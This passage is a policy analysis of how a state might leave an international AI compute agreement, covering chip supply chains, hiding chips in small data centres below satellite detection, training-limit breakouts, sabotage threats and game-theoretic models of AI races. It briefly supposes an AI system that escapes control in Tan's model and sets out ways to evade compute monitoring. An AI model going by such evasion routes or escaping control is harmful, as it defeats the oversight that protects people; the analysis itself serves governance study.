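Few states could raise their output of AI chips on their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. A state with enough wafers for 80,000 chips a month but enough memory for 40,000 can finish only 40,000. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but most countries that left an agreement could see their output fall as foreign suppliers cut them off. To calculate a pace ratio for chips, outsiders would have to know the capacity of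 every production stage and how much memory the state had stockpiled.

### Finished chips keep their value

When a state stops making chips, it keeps the ones it has. In the example, going back to 50,000 chips a month would still leave the state with the 150,000 extra chips. To return to the total it would otherwise have had, it would have to stop producing AI chips for three months or give up 150,000.

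The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At that rate, new chips that matched a three-year-old stockpile would cost about a third of what the state originally paid. This matters less for breaking a training limit than for a company competing with rivals that have newer chips, because an old chip that still works performs as many operations per second as when it was new. Old chips would also lose their value more slowly if the agreement held back the production of better ones.

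A state can reverse uranium enrichment by diluting the uranium, but to reverse a build-up of chips it would have to put them back under monitoring, send them abroad or destroy them. Forethought expects governments to resist destroying large numbers of data centres and fabs because they would be so valuable. A state that had stockpiled chips as leverage might therefore find them too useful to give up.

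### Moving chips out of sight

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves large data centres where they are. A state with one at home could therefore end the monitoring of its chips without moving them, by expelling the inspectors. Plan A would make this harder by placing most new data centres abroad, within the rival's reach.

A state might still want to scatter its chips to hide them or protect them from attack. Trucks can move the chips in days, but the chips need buildings with enough power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. A state could therefore divide 100,000 chips among a dozen or so sites near or below that size. Training one large model across these sites would be harder, because the chips would have to exchange data over long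 distances.

Reversing this step is easier in one way than surrendering plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly. The draft's register would also list serial numbers for chips that had them. If 100,000 chips with registered serial numbers left a data centre and 99,000 came back, inspectors could identify the missing 1,000. They would have no such list for chips made after inspectors left the fab. A state that wanted to keep this step reversible should therefore let inspectors stay at the fab, even if it had barred them from its data centres.

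### Exceeding the training limit

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their theoretical speed. On the same assumptions, larger clusters would take much less time.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
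|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A state with 100,000 chips in one place could therefore break the limit within a few hours. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. That is much faster than the JCPOA's 35 days, but still too slow to interrupt the training run.

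A state could break the limit without building a dangerous model, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, to leave room for better algorithms. The state could exceed it slightly, as Iran did when it enriched uranium to 4.5 percent, above its limit of 3.67 percent. But nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and the amount changes as algorithms improve, so this threshold is much less clear than the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

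Inspectors at the data centre could probably tell that a training run had started, but outsiders would find it much harder. From above, a data centre may look much the same whether it is training a model or running a finished one for customers. The agreement could give inspectors some extra warning by having slower cables fitted between chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Training needs faster connections than running a finished model does, so a state would have to rewire the building before it could train anything large.

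Once training is finished, the state can offer to delete the model, but it can't prove that no copy survives. Its engineers would also remember what they had learned, as Iran's did after testing better centrifuges. An unfinished run is easier to trade away. A state could announce that it was training a model to 10²⁶ FLOP, let inspectors watch and offer to stop halfway. Getting halfway would take two months with 10,000 chips, which would leave some time to bargain, but only six days with 100,000.

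## Would that state pace its chip production or go at full speed?

A state that left an AI compute agreement would probably raise its chip production gradually, but it would have strong reasons to run the chips it already had at full speed. Extra chips would take about five months to arrive, but a training run on existing chips could break the agreed limit within hours.

Faster chip production might matter little at first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state has a million AI chips and makes 50,000 a month. At that rate, it will have 1.6 million after a year. If it starts enough wafers for 80,000 a month on the day it leaves the agreement, the extra chips arrive only in the last seven months, and it ends the year with 1.81 million, or 13 percent more. It could add far more computing power to its research within days by taking chips from customers. Production would matter more if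 the agreement had halted it, but even then, a restart at 50,000 a month would add only 350,000 chips in the first year.

### Fear of sabotage and attack

In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government would first sabotage a dangerous project covertly. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that took the threat seriously would have the same reason to go slowly as Iran had when it feared an airstrike.

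In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that the threat would work, partly because nobody can say clearly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks had suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as the trigger. But AI speeds up researchers' work gradually, so a state could approach that point without any single step that seemed to justify a strike. These are Schelling's salami tactics again, and they work best when a state keeps its small steps quiet. A state that wanted concessions would have to announce its steps, which might help its rivals decide where to draw the line.

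MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project, not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good copy if someone tampers with the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises described in the critique, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. This is weak evidence because there were few games and the players risked nothing. But if real governments expect the same result, the threat of sabotage will slow them down less.

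Physical attack is a more serious threat. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that data centres are large, fixed and expensive, and depend on local power and water. Iran has already struck data centres in the Gulf, which the institute interpreted partly as a threat of more attacks if Iran's demands were not met. But those strikes weren't meant to stop a dangerous AI project, and bombing a data centre in the Gulf is much less dangerous than bombing one in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Fear of attack should therefore slow a small state more than either of the two largest AI powers.

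As a remedy, MIRI suggests setting the limits earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. A state would then have good reason to pace its chip production, because a sudden rise in output could by itself provoke an attack. If other governments threatened to act only against automated AI research, the state could expand its fabs with less fear of attack.

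### Suppliers, trade and a way back

Most states couldn't expand chip production for long without foreign machines, memory and processors. Some suppliers might keep shipping while diplomats talked if the state increased production gradually, but a sudden increase would probably lead their governments to cut it off. A state that expected to be cut off anyway should buy as much memory and as many spare parts as it could before announcing anything. Unusual stockpiling before a mild first step would therefore suggest that the state expected to lose its suppliers and might not keep to a slow pace.

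Trade gives the United States and China another reason to hold back, as their disputes since 2025 have shown. But a government that expected a decisive lead within months might accept a year of lost trade, particularly if it thought it could repair its economy after winning.

A state might also want the agreement back on better terms, which would give it reason to keep its gains small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements that rely on AI chips with built-in devices to check or enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement could recover from a violation that had not given the violator too large an advantage, though the violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time. They also warn that the discovery of one secret data centre would make others wonder how many more there were.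 An announced breach avoids some of that suspicion, so a state that hopes to return should prefer to break the rules openly.

### Why speed might seem safer

When Iran restarted enrichment, the United States could punish it or bomb it, but had no reason to respond by enriching uranium itself. But if a state breaks an AI agreement, its rivals' obvious response is to resume their own development, since they would already have the chips and the staff. A state that provoked such a race while working at a tenth of its capacity would lose the protection of the agreement and fall behind.

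In the extreme case, even the fear of a disaster that would harm everyone doesn't slow the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors who each decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system. The first gets nearly all the benefits, but if the system escapes control, both suffer. A simplified version with invented numbers gives the idea. Suppose that whoever deploys first has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each side 100, and otherwise wins a prize worth 10. Deploying first is then worth

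0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23.

Deploying first is a terrible bet, with an expected value of −23. But if a state expects its rival to deploy when it waits, waiting is worth −0.3 × 100 = −30, so the state is 7 better off deploying first. It would still be 7 better off if the harm from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, because the risk of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys.

Tan's argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless. Tan contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first. A state that has just left a working agreement is between these two situations. Its rivals have stopped, and might stay stopped if its first steps are small. If it goes at full speed, they will go ahead too, as Tan assumes. This is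 the best argument for pacing in a dangerous race, although it works only if the state's leaders believe their rivals have really stopped.

Other states might act before they know which pace the state has chosen. A state that gives four or twelve months' notice, or announces each step, lets them restart their research, stop supplies or prepare an attack. The remaining members could also move very fast. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement that only monitors chips leaves its members with large amounts of computing power that they could immediately use for forbidden work. Forethought makes a similar point about software under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal. Companies would publish new algorithms, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A defector could then adopt all the banned ones almost at once.

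### A pause that shortens its own warning time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how the danger of a breakout could grow while everyone obeys the rules. In its model, two countries pause development of more capable AI when the leader is six months ahead of the follower. At first, the follower makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest through its own research. If the leader stands still, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

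Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development after a year, it has four times the computing power it had when the pause began, so it catches up sooner.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Is the agreement still worth its monitoring costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | Yes |
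| 6 | 10.25 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | No |

The last column depends on how much each country wants to cheat and how much it will pay to catch the other. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to continued cooperation, 3.2 to a breakout that nobody answers and 1 to an open race. A cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. To make cheating unattractive, the chance of catching it must be at least

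0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32 percent.

If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month, the chance of a finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring at that rate costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable response window is then

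0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months. From then on, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would outweigh the agreement's value to either country.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control, and the result is also sensitive to other inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is workable through month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the first day. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement is workable through month 10.9. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause by a follower that cheats from the start still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts.

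A more basic limit is that the model can't show whether a state would pace its chip production. It describes secret advances, and a country that starts one is committed to a full advance until the end. The country cannot announce a small step, wait for an offer and stop. The model can still show how little time others might have if they wrongly expected pacing.

### How much does going slowly delay an AI programme?

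One of Gan's formulas can be adapted to a state that does hold back. It describes a follower that learns nothing from the leader and has to catch up through its own research. In the model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress, so cutting it to a quarter only halves the speed. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, starts six months behind and uses a fraction *s* of its full research computing after *d* months of pause, its catch-up time in months is

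17.3 × ln(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−*d*/12) ÷ √*s*).

| Fraction of full research computing used | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Catch-up time after two years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| A quarter | 8.0 months | 2.4 months |
| A tenth | 11.3 months | 3.6 months |

An enrichment plant running at a quarter of its capacity takes four times as long to do the same work, but here a programme running at a quarter of its capacity takes less than twice as long to catch up. After a two-year pause, even a follower using a tenth of its research computing would catch up within four months. A pace ratio based on chips or computing power could therefore make a state seem much more restrained than it was.

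The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, especially about how much extra computing speeds up research. If every experiment needed large amounts of computing, holding back most of it would cause a longer delay. A government deciding whether a restart is slow enough to tolerate would have to estimate this effect, which nobody has measured well.

### Why the models leave pacing out

Aarne and Petrie's model of defection is simpler than Gan's. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Leaving is attractive if

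value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after leaving first

is greater than 1. With a victory worth 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should leave only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If victory is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough. They acknowledge that these results are sensitive to the value of victory, which governments would have to guess.

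Aarne and Petrie also admit that they treat defection as all or nothing and assume that any detected violation ends the agreement. Real governments have many options in between, such as refusing one inspection, deploying an unverified model or training one in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie doubt that including these would overturn their main findings. They may be right about when a state would want to race, but a state that wanted to bargain would use exactly the options their model omits. The competitors in Tan's model likewise choose only between waiting and deploying. So the absence of slow restarts from these models is no evidence that states would avoid them.

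The models suggest that a slow restart would be foolish if rivals treated a small step as the end of the agreement and the state had only an even chance in the race that followed. By Aarne and Petrie's formula, its prospects would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, which is about a third less than their value of 1 under the agreement. A state would therefore choose small steps only if it believed that the others would respond with small steps of their own. An agreement that listed limited penalties for limited breaches would make that belief more reasonable.

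### A larger prize

In the earlier illustration of a nuclear restart, the state weighed concessions and progress towards a bomb against the chance of attack. With a prize of 50 for full-speed progress and a 40 percent chance of attack at that speed, the best pace was about 80 percent of full speed. A lead in AI might be worth much more than a bomb, but raising the prize to 200 increases the best pace only to about 87 percent, because an attack still wipes out the whole prize.

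The result changes if attacks only delay AI projects, as MIRI expects. Suppose the state keeps half the prize after an attack.

| | Attack destroys the whole prize | Attack destroys half the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize of 50** | Best pace about 0.8 | Best pace about 0.98 |
| **Prize of 200** | Best pace about 0.87 | Full speed |

The amount an attack would destroy therefore matters more here than the value of the lead. A state could expect to keep much of what it had after an attack if it had spare data centres and copies of its models in several places, but not if it had only one large site.

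The example also assumes that half the pace earns half the prize, which is wrong if the first country to finish takes everything. Suppose a state wins the prize of 50 only by running at 90 percent or more of its maximum pace, and an attack destroys the whole prize. Sprinting at 90 percent is then worth about 34. A state that bargains instead does best at about 37 percent, which is worth 4.7. Any pace between those two carries more risk than bargaining at 37 percent and still wins no prize. In a race like this, we should expect either a clearly limited restart or one close to full speed, and a state might switch abruptly from one to the other.

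### Plan A's answer to collapse

Plan A's designers think their agreement might fail. Astral Codex Ten calls such a failure the biggest risk of moving too slowly towards safe superintelligence, and cites the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA), which it says barely lasted two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal breaks down, the world should return to roughly where it was before the deal. Otherwise the governments would resume their race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

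The plan therefore puts new chips where the rival can destroy them. According to Forethought, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission. If one country broke the deal, the other would cut off this permission and destroy that country's data centres, and would lose its own in return. Each country would keep a reserve of chips outside this arrangement. The United States would have 80 percent of the reserves, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent, matching their shares before the deal.

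If this worked, a state would gain little by rushing, because it would lose most of its computing power soon after it was caught. Forethought doubts that it would work, and its first objection is that the agreement would make any later race much faster. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, runs about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. Each hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

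A state could hardly bargain step by step during a process that took two weeks, because other governments might need that long just to agree on what had happened. Each state would also know that its rivals could finish before it responded, so even a state that prefers the agreement would have a reason to move first.

Forethought's greater worry is that the rival would choose not to destroy the data centres. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here discourage them from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destruction would also leave China further behind. In 2040 it would have 20 percent of the world's computing power to America's 35 percent, but only a tenth as much as the United States once both were down to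 their reserves. The United States might also have copied its best models to safety before the attack.

The destruction would have to go further than data centres, because a country that still had its fabs could quickly make new chips, and one that still had advanced robots could build new fabs. Forethought concludes that the two governments would have to be ready to destroy most of their physical economies. The pressure against this would be enormous, given that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax controls on its chip sales.

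In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic objected that Plan A says almost nothing about how governments would settle disputes before destroying each other's computing power. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous. A government could also use the threat for unrelated purposes. If China came to depend less on AI than the United States did, it might trigger the destruction just to gain an advantage. The project replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and that it would welcome an improved procedure.

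A government that can respond only by wrecking both economies will probably ignore a missed report or a slightly oversized training run, so a state leaving the agreement could safely take small steps for some time. Once it decided to take a large one, it would have strong reason to finish before its rival could act. Plan A's chips might allow a limited, reversible response. A rival could withhold permission from one percent of them for a week, then restore it if the breach ended. However, the state might use the warning to disable the permission mechanism on its other chips.

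If governments began by halting the growth of computing power, as Forethought prefers, a collapse of the agreement would leave less unused capacity to exploit. Adding chips later would also be much easier than destroying chips already built. But Forethought is not sure that this approach is safer, because it relies on better software, which could leak to secret projects.

### Three kinds of state

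No state has ever left such an agreement, so any prediction has to be conditional.

A leading power would have the most room to go slowly. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower races while the leader devotes only 5 percent of its computing to making AI more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The leader stays ahead, and if it halted at any point, the follower would need at least 4.5 months to catch up. A leading power that left the agreement over a dispute about terms, and thought its rivals depended heavily on its discoveries, would probably take limited steps and let its fabs grow at their usual rate. It would be much more likely to go at full speed if it suspected a secret foreign project or if its leaders wanted a permanent advantage.

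A close follower's choice would depend on its own computing power. The follower in Gan's main example can do research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed without the leader's help. If it sprinted openly, the leader could restart and would probably win, so this follower should prefer to bargain or cheat in secret. A follower with as much computing power as the leader has a much better chance, since it could catch a halted leader in 4.4 months at the start of a pause and in just over a month two years in. If its government thought AI would be decisive, it would probably go at full speed and give no notice. Other governments should be least willing to rely on restraint in this case.

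A smaller state that depended on foreign suppliers would probably produce few extra chips even if it tried. If those suppliers cut it off, its fabs might make fewer chips than before even at full capacity. Its leverage would come from the chips it already had and from the inspectors it could exclude. It would also be easier to punish or attack, so it would have the best reasons to imitate Iran in 2019 and take small, announced steps that it could offer to reverse in return for trade or security. It might still begin by rushing chips to unmonitored sites before anyone could stop it.

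### Preparing for full speed

Other governments should prepare for the fastest pace that is technically possible, even if they expect a state to hold back, because the state can change its mind much faster than they can build a response. In December 2024, Iran increased its output of uranium enriched to 60 percent at Fordow about sevenfold, mainly by changing what it fed into the centrifuges. A data centre could switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model in days, or in a few weeks if workers first had to install faster cables.

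The time available to detect a violation also shrinks during the agreement. A rule that inspectors must find a violation within a year would suit the start of Gan's pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later, discovering a breakout after ten months would be too late, because the follower would have caught up after 8.61 months. After two years, a leader that needed two months to restart its own work would have to discover the breakout within about 3.7 months. Against a follower with equal computing power, it would have no time, since the follower could catch up before the leader had restarted. Governments would therefore have to tighten deadlines as the pause went on, shorten their restart times, or limit the growth of computing power.

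The other states can prepare for a sprint without treating every breach as one. If they respond to a late chip register with a full embargo or a race of their own, the state already faces the consequences of going at full speed and has little reason not to. They could instead keep their own research teams and data centres ready to restart within weeks, tell the state so, and respond with a small penalty that they would lift when the register arrived.
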